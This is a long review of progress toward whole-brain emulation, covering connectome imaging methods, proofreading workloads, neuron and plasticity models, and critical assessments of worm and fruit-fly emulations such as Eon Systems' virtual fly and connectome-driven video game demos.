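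Researchers have two main ways to get a three-dimensional image. In the first, they cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. *Complete Connectomic Reconstruction of Olfactory Projection Neurons in the Fly Brain* uses such a dataset, covering a whole female fly brain at a resolution of 4 by 4 nanometres within a slice and 40 nanometres between slices. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The method is fast and preserves the slices, but thin fibres are easy to lose between slices because the resolution in the third dimension is coarse.

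In the second method, the microscope images the surface of a block, removes a very thin layer and images the new surface. If an ion beam removes the layers, the resolution can be equally fine in every direction, which makes tracing easier. But the process is slow, and the beam destroys each layer, so it can't be imaged again. *A connectome of a learning and memory center* reports a five-week run on a piece of fly brain measuring 40 by 50 by 120 micrometres, at a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction.

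Researchers can also save time by imaging most of the tissue at low resolution. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* describes tracing the main branches of neurons across a whole brain region in low-resolution images, and mapping synapses only in selected volumes. This suits comparisons between species, but an emulation needs synapses mapped everywhere, so low-resolution images could at most guide the tracing.

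### Swelling for expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy gets around the resolution limit of light microscopes by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak a section in chemicals that form a gel throughout it. They anchor the proteins to the gel and loosen the tissue so that it no longer resists stretching. The gel then swells in water and moves the anchored molecules farther apart. A 16-fold expansion makes a 50-nanometre-wide axon 800 nanometres wide, which is large enough to resolve with a light microscope.

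Gels that swell a lot in one step are convenient but fragile. *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy* describes one that expands about 11-fold and gives an estimated resolution of 25 nanometres, but has poor mechanical properties once swollen. Other protocols achieve greater expansion by swelling the tissue repeatedly, embedding it in a new gel each time. Each added gel increases the risk of uneven swelling, which distorts the shapes of neurons and prevents neighbouring sections from lining up.

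Swelling also makes imaging harder. A 16-fold expansion in length spreads the same number of fluorescent molecules through about 4,000 times the volume. *Rapid lightsheet fluorescence imaging of whole Drosophila brains at nanoscale resolution* points to light-sheet microscopes as one solution. They light up only one thin plane at a time, so the rest of the sample doesn't fade before it is imaged.

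The closest rival to electron microscopy is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025), Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold, stained all its proteins to make cell outlines visible, and imaged a volume of about a million cubic micrometres. They could follow the finest axons as well as dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit. They checked the tracing against neurons they had labelled separately, and compared their connection statistics with earlier results from electron microscopy.

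| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Image points of 4 × 4 × 40 nm with slices, or 8 nm in every direction with an ion beam | Effective optical resolution of about 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth |
| Chemical information | Shows shapes in greyscale and reveals very little about which proteins are present | Shows chosen proteins in the same volume as the cell outlines |
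| Maturity | Has produced complete connectomes of worms and flies, and images of cubic millimetres of mouse and human cortex | Has produced about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Equipment | Fast systems are scarce and cost millions of dollars | A standard light microscope, which is slower at present |

The resolution figures are not quite comparable, because those for electron microscopy give the size of each image point, while those for LICONN give the smallest distance at which it can tell two points apart. Electron microscopy is still ahead on resolution and maturity, so a team that wanted a complete wiring diagram today would probably choose it. For an emulation, the chemical information may matter more, because modellers with only a wiring diagram have to guess how strongly each synapse acts.

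The choice between LICONN and electron microscopy probably won't depend on speed. LICONN recorded about 17 million image points per second, compared with an effective 100 to 200 million for the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with up to 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that LICONN was slower because Tavakoli and colleagues used an ordinary microscope, and that faster optics could close the gap. No one has yet shown this at LICONN's resolution.

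### Tracing the neurons

Software first has to align the images. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that leaves misalignments in 0.06% of neighbouring image pairs. But an axon 1 millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so at that rate it would still pass through about 30 misaligned pairs.

Segmentation software then groups image points by cell. Flood-filling networks, for example, start from one point inside a neuron and repeatedly add neighbouring points that seem to belong to it. Tavakoli and colleagues used the same kind of network for LICONN, so progress in segmentation helps both kinds of microscopy.

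The software makes two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, so the synapses on the detached pieces are missing from the neuron's record. A merge error joins parts of different neurons, which adds false connections. A fragment with no cell body suggests a split, and a neuron with two cell bodies is certainly a merge. To find less obvious errors, someone has to examine the images closely. Merges usually damage a model more than splits do, because one false join can link two large circuits.

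Even rare errors add up over a long fibre. If the software had a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing an axon at each image, it would lose about 63% of the 1-millimetre axons somewhere along the way. People therefore check and correct its output, which is called proofreading. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes current segmentation as exceptionally accurate, but says large connectomes still need proofreading.

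### How long proofreading takes

Schons puts proofreading at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches. For the fly,

$$139{,}255 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\text{ h} \approx 46{,}000\text{ h}, \qquad 139{,}255 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ h} \approx 70{,}000\text{ h}.$$

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 23 to 35 person-years. The real project took about 33, so the estimate is reasonable. For the mouse,

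$$7 \times 10^{7} \times 40\text{ h} = 2.8 \times 10^{9}\text{ h},$$

or 1.4 million person-years. The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly, and each takes roughly 100 times as long.

The 40-hour figure could be too high or too low. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it comes from tracing the nearby branches of a pyramidal neuron's axon in mouse cortex, which are among the hardest things to trace. Many mouse neurons are far simpler, so 40 hours is too high as an average. But the figure leaves out the axon's distant branches, so it is too low for neurons that have them. Image quality also matters. Zanichelli and colleagues report a fivefold improvement for similar axons in a newer dataset, which would mean about 8 hours.

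#### PATHFINDER

Google's PATHFINDER automates much of this work. It generates many possible ways to join the fragments from segmentation, and a second network then tests whether each assembled shape looks like a real neuron. This network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it can reject joins that produce implausible branching or curvature. It also processes a larger part of the neuron at once than segmentation software does.

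Schons puts the reduction in human work at about 80-fold. That would cut the time per mouse neuron from 40 hours to half an hour, about what a fly neuron takes without the reduction. The whole mouse brain would still take 35 million hours, or more than 17 years for a thousand full-time proofreaders.

The total may be considerably lower. Schons also says PATHFINDER handles about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of human work, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours. The exact improvement Zanichelli and colleagues report is 84-fold, which implies a speed of 800 cubic micrometres per hour without PATHFINDER, or around 9 hours per neuron. The improvement therefore seems to be measured from a baseline well below 40 hours.

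| Assumption for a whole mouse brain | Hours per neuron | Total hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cortical neurons, current tools | 40 | 2.8 billion | 1.4 million |
| Newer images, fivefold improvement | 8 | 560 million | 280,000 |
| 80-fold saving on 40 hours | 0.5 | 35 million | 17,500 |
| PATHFINDER's speed per volume | 0.1 | 7.4 million | 3,700 |

All four rows assume that someone proofreads the entire brain to the same standard. PATHFINDER's figure comes from a preprint that used high-quality images from one kind of microscope, and may not hold for other datasets. Even at half an hour per neuron, a human brain would need 43 billion hours of proofreading, so human emulation would require almost complete automation.

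*Autoproof* (2025) describes another attempt, a model that learned from corrections people had already made to the male fly's nervous system. Its developers estimate that it could deliver 90% of the value of a guided proofreading procedure at 80% lower cost. The saving is smaller than PATHFINDER's, but the work shows that finished connectomes can serve as training data for the next ones. The missing 10% matters if errors concentrate in particular cell types, because a brain model built from the connectome would then get those cells consistently wrong.

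#### Protein barcodes

E11 Bio, a focused research organisation (a time-limited non-profit set up like a start-up to build one scientific tool), wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins. Each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins, which serves as a barcode. The researchers then expand the tissue, add antibodies that attach to the markers, and read the combinations as colours. Software can use these barcodes to match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is missing, which no method based on shape alone can do reliably.

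With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible barcodes. A human brain has about 2,500 times as many neurons, so many neurons would share a barcode. Sharing does the most harm when the two neurons also touch. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million human neurons, roughly 1 in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Position in the brain could help to separate most of the other neurons that share barcodes.

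Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. The viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, and each neuron has to carry its markers evenly out to its furthest branches. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. If the markers fade along an axon, its far end can appear to have a different barcode from its cell body, which would create the split errors that barcodes are supposed to remove. The neurons also have to make the proteins while they are alive, so barcoding won't work on a brain that is already preserved. Emulating a human this way would require delivering genes throughout a living person's brain.

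### Labelling molecules

Two synapses can look the same under an electron microscope but contain different receptors, the proteins that respond to the chemical signal. Modellers need to know which receptors each synapse has, because receptors help determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target and how quickly it acts.

In expanded tissue, researchers can attach fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins. Tavakoli and colleagues marked proteins typical of excitatory and of inhibitory synapses, along with a protein found in gap junctions, the channels that join cells electrically. Gap junctions are about 2 nanometres wide and hard to find by electron microscopy.

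A team can label more proteins in repeated rounds of staining, washing and imaging. Published protocols have reached about 20. Each round takes time and risks distorting the sample, so researchers would like to label only what a model needs, but nobody knows what that is. Schons warns that accurate models might need hundreds of different labels.

The alternative is to predict molecules from structure. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a network to predict the location of some synaptic proteins from cell outlines alone, and its predictions were accurate on images not used in training. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work in mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. Such predictions reduce the need for staining, but they could fail without warning in a brain region or species where no one has tested them. A few stained samples from each region would reveal such failures.

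### Choosing a neuron model

The wiring diagram shows where signals can travel, and the neuron model determines what each cell does with them. One of the simplest models that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$\tau_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t), \qquad \text{if } V \geq V_{\text{th}}: \text{ spike, then } V \leftarrow V_{\text{reset}}$$

- $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and $dV/dt$ is how fast it changes with time $t$.
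- $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the voltage to which the neuron returns when it gets no input.
- $I(t)$ is the current flowing in at time $t$, mostly from synapses.
- $R$ is the membrane's electrical resistance, so $R\,I$ is the voltage change that a steady current would eventually cause.
- $\tau_m$ is the membrane time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage responds. It equals $R$ times the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge.
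- $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold at which the neuron fires, and $V_{\text{reset}}$ is the voltage at which it starts again.

The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back to rest, and the second adds the input. For example, a neuron might rest and reset at −65 millivolts, fire at −50 and have a time constant of 20 milliseconds. An input with $R\,I = 10$ millivolts can raise the voltage only to −55, so the neuron never fires. With $R\,I = 20$ millivolts, the voltage reaches the threshold after $20 \ln(20/5) \approx 28$ milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times per second.

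Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the model needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. But it treats the whole neuron as a single point and can't produce bursts of spikes or computations within separate branches.

Hodgkin-Huxley models describe the ion channels, the proteins in the membrane through which charged atoms flow. A multi-compartment version divides the neuron into pieces, each with its own voltage:

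$$C_k \frac{dV_k}{dt} = -\sum_c g_{k,c}\,(V_k - E_c) + \sum_j g_{kj}\,(V_j - V_k) + I_k(t)$$

Here $V_k$, $C_k$ and $I_k$ are the voltage, capacitance and input current of compartment $k$. The first sum adds up the currents through each type of ion channel $c$. Each current depends on $g_{k,c}$, which reflects how many channels of that type are open, and on how far $V_k$ is from $E_c$, the voltage at which the current stops. Further equations describe how the channels open and close as the voltage changes. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments $j$, where $g_{kj}$ measures how easily current flows between compartments $k$ and $j$.

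A single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond. Five compartments at 800 operations each take 4,000 per millisecond, 100 times the upper figure for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The total computation for a whole brain model rises by a smaller factor, because the model also has to process synapses whichever neuron model it uses. Zanichelli and colleagues' highest estimate for a mouse neuron, which uses five compartments, is about 13 times their lowest, which uses the simpler model.

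The simple model is better for testing whether the wiring alone explains a behaviour, since it has few parameters to get wrong. Detailed models suit neurons whose branches process inputs separately, but each added channel type needs data that researchers may not have. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation requires neurons with compartments, which excludes point neurons. Researchers can test whether that standard is too strict. If adding compartments to a model stops improving its predictions for new experiments, the simpler version was probably detailed enough.

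### Fitting the parameters

Fitting an emulation resembles training a neural network, except that the model has to match recordings of neurons instead of predicting text. Researchers used to adjust the parameters by hand. Many then turned to genetic algorithms, which generate sets of parameters, keep the best and vary them. Newer simulators let researchers use gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step and is also used to train language models.

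A model can fit a neuron's recordings well and still have the wrong parameters. In the integrate-and-fire equation, $R$ and $I$ appear only as a product. If the time constant is fixed separately, a neuron with twice the resistance and half the synaptic current produces exactly the same voltages and spikes. Researchers can't distinguish the two by passive recording, but they can calculate $R$ directly by injecting a known current. Such interventions are especially valuable because real neurons have many more parameters that can compensate for one another.

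Modellers can also drop the biological equations and train a general neural network to predict brain activity. This avoids wrong assumptions about neurons, but the network has to learn everything from recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that modelling even the worm this way would require almost ten times as many recordings as exist. The result might also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

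If a brain is too large to record in full, modellers would have to set the model's parameters from the brain's structure, using rules worked out in small animals. Those rules might not transfer between species, but modellers could test this with recordings from a small part of the larger brain that they hadn't used to fit the model.

### Adding plasticity

A model with fixed synapses can respond to the world but can't form lasting memories. Modellers therefore need rules for how synapses change. Some changes fade within seconds, and standard models fit these well. In one model, each synapse has a supply of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers.

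Lasting changes are much harder. A common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes the strength $w$ of a synapse according to the time $\Delta t$ from a spike in the sending neuron to one in the receiving neuron:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The synapse gets stronger if the sender fires first and weaker if it fires second. $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the changes, and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how quickly the effect fades as the time between spikes increases, usually over tens of milliseconds. The basic rule fails to match experiments with bursts or different firing rates. More elaborate versions account for several spikes or the calcium inside the synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues also require a minimal emulation to include how neurons grow new synapses and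 remove old ones, which none of these rules describes.

Plasticity is the least certain step because researchers can't observe it in the detail they need. Imaging at synaptic resolution requires dead tissue and usually destroys it, so each brain gives one snapshot. Microscopes for living brains resolve about half a micrometre at best, which is the size of a whole synapse, and they reach only the outer layers of a mouse's brain. Researchers can compare animals killed at different times after learning, but this gives only average differences between brains, which also vary for reasons other than learning. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but the conditions are artificial, and the same rules may not hold during normal behaviour.

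Errors in plasticity also build up. A slightly wrong neuron model might mistime some spikes, but a slightly wrong learning rule keeps altering the synapses, and the altered activity then drives further changes. The simplest rules, which strengthen synapses between neurons that fire together, cause runaway growth unless modellers add something to limit it. More subtly, a model might behave normally for a few minutes and then gradually lose skills the original brain had, which a short test would miss.

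Many modellers leave out lasting plasticity. Their models are still useful for studying how a circuit responds over seconds. A trained language model also has fixed parameters, but it has already been trained and can use new information in its input. Similarly, an emulation of an educated person without lasting plasticity might keep that person's knowledge but be unable to add to it. A generic human emulation without plasticity could never acquire an education, so it could not become an AGI.

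### Connecting the model to a body

Finally, modellers need to turn events in a simulated world into activity in sensory neurons, and activity in motor neurons into movement. The movement changes the next sensory input, so modellers are testing the emulated brain under conditions it partly creates. Physics engines developed for robotics, such as MuJoCo, can already simulate bodies with joints and ground contact.

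The main choice is how closely to copy the original body. Learned movements depend on the length and weight of the limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body affect mood and drives, so a poor copy could make a good brain model perform badly. But people keep their memories and personality after losing limbs or having parts of the ear replaced. A generic body is probably enough if the model can adapt to it, which again depends on plasticity.

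When the simulated animal falls over, the cause could be the brain model, the body or the translation between them. Modellers can narrow it down by feeding recorded activity from a real animal into the same body and checking whether the body moves correctly. The simulated animal may also walk well despite a poor brain model, if software trained to produce walking sits between the motor neurons and the legs. A simple way to check is to scramble the brain model's wiring. If the animal still walks well, the walking can't have come from the connectome.

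## Judging whether an emulation works: the worm, the fly and the mouse

Behaving convincingly in a simulated body is only one of the tests an emulation should pass. Researchers have tried some of these tests on models of worms, flies and fish, and no model has passed them all.

### What an emulation should contain and what it should do

Zanichelli and colleagues set a standard for a minimal brain emulation that lists what the model must contain. It needs a complete wiring diagram with verified synapses, the neurons of roughly the whole body, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, and synapses that can change, grow and disappear. It also needs several interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and time steps of microseconds or less. They scored published models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all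 ten.

What a model does matters more than what it contains, since a model with simpler neurons that did everything a real brain does would be a good reason to shorten the list. There are four main ways to test a model:

- Held-out activity. Modellers fit the model to some recordings and use it to predict others. Predicting the next few minutes of a recording is easier than predicting a situation the model has never met. A low error also means little by itself. If activity changes slowly, simply repeating the last value can score well.
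- Perturbation. Experimenters silence or activate chosen neurons in living animals, and the model has to predict which other neurons respond or what the animal does. This is where a model fitted only to passive recordings is most likely to fail.
- Behaviour in a body. The model has to turn sensory input into movement and cope with the consequences. This looks the most convincing on video but is the easiest to fake.
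- Learning. Experience has to change the model's behaviour in the way it changes the animal's, over days and not just seconds.

### The worm: a complete map and few measurements

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count (Zanichelli and colleagues give 300). Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, though it was a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Other teams have since mapped around ten individual worms. They found that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much this matters for a model.

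OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to the moving body. Its developers had electrical recordings for only a few of the ion channels, so they used values from other species for the rest. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the worm touches or smells affects what it does.

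BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates the feedback between a worm's brain, body and surroundings. It has 136 detailed neurons, about 45% of the worm's total, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network reproduced the activity seen in calcium imaging.

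The reported mean squared error on the correlations between pairs of neurons is 0.076, so the typical error is its square root, about 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the developers tuned the synapses to match this kind of data, the figure seems to measure how well the fitting worked rather than how well the model predicts anything new. They also found that removing synapses and branches from the model impaired forward movement, but that would count as a perturbation test only if someone compared the results with the same changes in living worms.

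General neural networks have done better at predicting activity they weren't trained on. Simeon and colleagues trained several kinds on the first half of recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. But they had no wiring diagram, senses or body, so they are simulations rather than emulations, even when their predictions are accurate.

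#### Why the map was not enough

A wiring diagram does not specify most of a model's parameters, and the recordings that could determine them cover only about half of the worm's neurons. For one of the larger datasets, researchers filmed around 150 head neurons in about 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each at 1.7 frames per second. No large dataset covers 90% of the neurons.

Even with better estimates of synapse strength, a model built only from synapses would miss the signals that neurons send by releasing chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of this chemical signalling, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring would predict. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues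 know of no worm simulation that includes them.

Defenders of emulation can reply that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its body bends constantly, so software loses track of individual neurons. Most of the neurons don't fire spikes, and their small, graded voltage changes barely show up in voltage imaging. To use electrodes, researchers have to immobilise the worm and cut it open, which rules out recording during behaviour. On this view, worm emulation has failed so far because researchers couldn't collect the data needed, and that is weak evidence about whether emulation can work.

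The reply is about half right. It explains why the parameters are missing, and the worm is a poor guide to animals whose neurons do spike. But it doesn't explain the finding by Randi and colleagues, whose recordings were good enough to show that the wiring itself was an incomplete guide. The worm is also the easiest animal in most other respects, since it is cheap to keep, easy to modify genetically and small enough to simulate on a home computer. A larger brain can be easier to record. Researchers have filmed about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain at once, but only about 1% in a mouse's.

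### The fly: what the wiring predicts by itself

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a fly's behaviour follows from wiring alone. They modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, the connectome of an adult female's brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe. That is 91% of the total, just above the threshold for calling a model "whole brain".

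The design is simple and involves no training. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants. One neuron's effect on another is the number of synapses between them multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the only free parameter. Software predicts from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, and the transmitter determines whether the effect is positive or negative. No neuron fires until the modellers switch some on.

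Researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis when the fly feeds. MN9 fired in every simulation with the original connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 with the weights randomly shuffled. The result therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring. But a random shuffle destroys many kinds of structure at once, so it can't show which of them matters.

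#### What the 91% measures

In the largest experiment, Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 cell types in the model and, using light, in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time. More informatively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked and raised only one false alarm. When the modellers activated each type more strongly, at 200 spikes per second instead of 50, the model raised five more false alarms.

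Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen, 84% did, or about 49 of the remaining 58. The 91% doesn't measure how much of the fly the model captures, because the predictions concern two behaviours, feeding and cleaning the antennae, and are mostly qualitative, such as whether a neuron responds or whether silencing it reduces feeding. Shiu and colleagues also say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

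Some of the model's correct predictions are more impressive than the percentages, because a biologist would probably have guessed wrong. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal is strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and calcium imaging confirmed this, although anyone going by the synapse counts would expect both groups to activate it. The likely reason is that the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that act on the same cell.

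The model also gets some neurons wrong, probably because of what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It is probably inhibitory, and the modelled neurons are silent at rest, so it has nothing to inhibit. Another neuron, Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever background inhibition or neuromodulation is important. The model also leaves out gap junctions, neuron shapes and internal states such as hunger.

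Lappalainen and colleagues handled the missing parameters differently in a separate model of the fly's visual system. They fixed the connectivity of 64 visual cell types and adjusted the remaining parameters by training the network to detect motion. The network then predicted real neural activity they had not used in training, and its predictions agreed with some 25 independent studies, according to *Муха на экране*, a review of the evidence in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант. This is the clearest success on held-out activity for any connectome-based model, but it covers only one system, whose function researchers already understood well enough to train a network for it.

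### Eon's fly: adding a body

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Futurism quoted co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it "a copy of a biological brain" and repeated a claim that the underlying model was 95% accurate. Троицкий вариант points out that this figure isn't in the 2024 paper. It may come from the screen's result of 101 out of 106, which is 95%.

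The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more careful. It describes the fly as combining published parts: the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Shiu now works for Eon. The new part is the loop connecting them, in which events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, selected neurons send commands to the body, and the body's movement changes the next input.

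Going through the behaviours one by one shows how much the wiring did:

- Feeding comes closest to being the wiring's work. The model's own connections carry the signal from taste neurons to MN9, and Eon's engineers treat MN9's activity as the command to feed.
- For grooming, "virtual dust" activates touch neurons on the antennae. The signal passes through the brain to neurons known to trigger cleaning, and a trained controller produces the leg movements.
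- In walking, the brain model affects only speed and direction, through a few descending neurons (cells that carry signals out of the brain). A published controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs.
- Vision runs but does very little. Eon calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative", because it doesn't substantially influence behaviour.

The engineers set by hand how strongly each stimulus drives its sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron changes the movement. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, but Eon uses only a handful. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for predicting where the fly goes, but it also implies that the leg movements are no evidence about the brain.

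Eon had little choice about some of this. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, and Andregg said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that his team couldn't trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Eon also says that internal state, hormones and learning are largely missing, and that the results don't prove structure alone is enough to recover the fly's behaviour. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the emulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

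Outsiders have been unable to check much of the work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published code for the 2024 brain model but not for the new connection to the body, and Троицкий вариант had found no peer-reviewed paper on that connection by the autumn. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, called for agreed success criteria and validation metrics. A useful check would be to look for activity that nobody built in. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a real upload should reproduce known patterns, such as the bump of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a fly turns and serves as its compass.

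#### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, which shows that a simulated fly's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain has been emulated correctly. The group connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through an artificial network, which was trained by reinforcement learning to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The hybrid walked with realistic joint movements and coordinated its six legs, even though the pairing makes no biological sense, since a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

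Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly the way Eon's was might also produce a walking fly. This seems right for walking but is less convincing for feeding, because Shiu and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that a fly with shuffled wiring would keep walking but no longer respond to sugar. Eon could settle this by publishing the same shuffling control for the embodied fly.

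There is some evidence that fly wiring helps even when a controller's behavior comes mostly from training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller with exactly the fly brain's network structure, and it outperformed controllers with rewired or random structures. So the connectome is probably a good starting point for learning to move a fly's body. But good performance doesn't make the trained network an emulation, because its activity may be nothing like a fly brain's.

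### The male fly map and the games

On 3 September 2026, a team from Janelia, Google and the University of Cambridge published the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system in *Cell*. It has about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and the proofreading took 44 person-years. Unlike FlyWire, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the eyes through the brain to the motor neurons. They no longer have to stop at descending neurons and guess the rest, though they still have to model the muscles.

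The cord may matter a lot. Another map of a whole fly nervous system, published in *Nature* in June, traces how it interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If local circuits control much of the behaviour, a model of the brain alone leaves out part of what produces it.

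Modellers can now also run the same simulation on a male and a female map. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports 262 cell types found in only one sex and another 114 that both sexes have but wire differently. If a prediction about a shared circuit holds on only one map, the prediction may come from a tracing error or from the quirks of one fly.

#### Flies that play video games

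Within days of the announcement, programmers had connected simulations based on the male map to video games. The most detailed project is Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game *Doom*. It converts each frame into signals for 3,335 visual neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). Activity spreads through the network, and Wormuth's code translates the response of certain cells into turning, moving or shooting. Other programmers connected the map to *Super Mario 64*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

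Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, argued that such projects validate the map's usefulness by showing that a mapped brain can turn arbitrary sensory data into functional decisions. This seems too generous. In the *Super Mario 64* video, Mario repeatedly jumps into a wall, and almost any network that responds to its input will produce some commands if a programmer assigns buttons to its cells.

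In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed the projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. He explains that programmers have to guess or fit what the connectome leaves out, such as the strength and delay of each connection. Some projects train a very flexible program on top of the connectome, and others train the connections themselves. In both cases, the training can produce the behaviour almost regardless of the wiring. The developer of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it was overtrained on one song and fails on others, so it can't be relying much on what it sees.

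Mineault's account suggests sorting all the fly projects, including Eon's, by where their adjustable numbers are. Shiu and colleagues' model has only one, so when it correctly predicts a surprising result, that success is mostly due to the wiring. Eon's brain model is equally constrained, but its links to the body have many hand-chosen values and its walking controller is trained. In the heavily trained game projects, most of the adjustable numbers are outside the measured wiring.

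Wormuth's project is a more interesting experiment than the others because it tests learning. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. The design copies a circuit that real flies use to learn what to avoid. According to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, Wormuth warns that there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed its conditioning tests. Infobae reports that the character still doesn't survive after thousands of rounds. This is weak evidence about the connectome, since a real fly might not learn *Doom* either. A fairer test would train the model to avoid an odour paired with punishment, which real flies can learn to do, and compare how quickly the model and real flies learn and forget.

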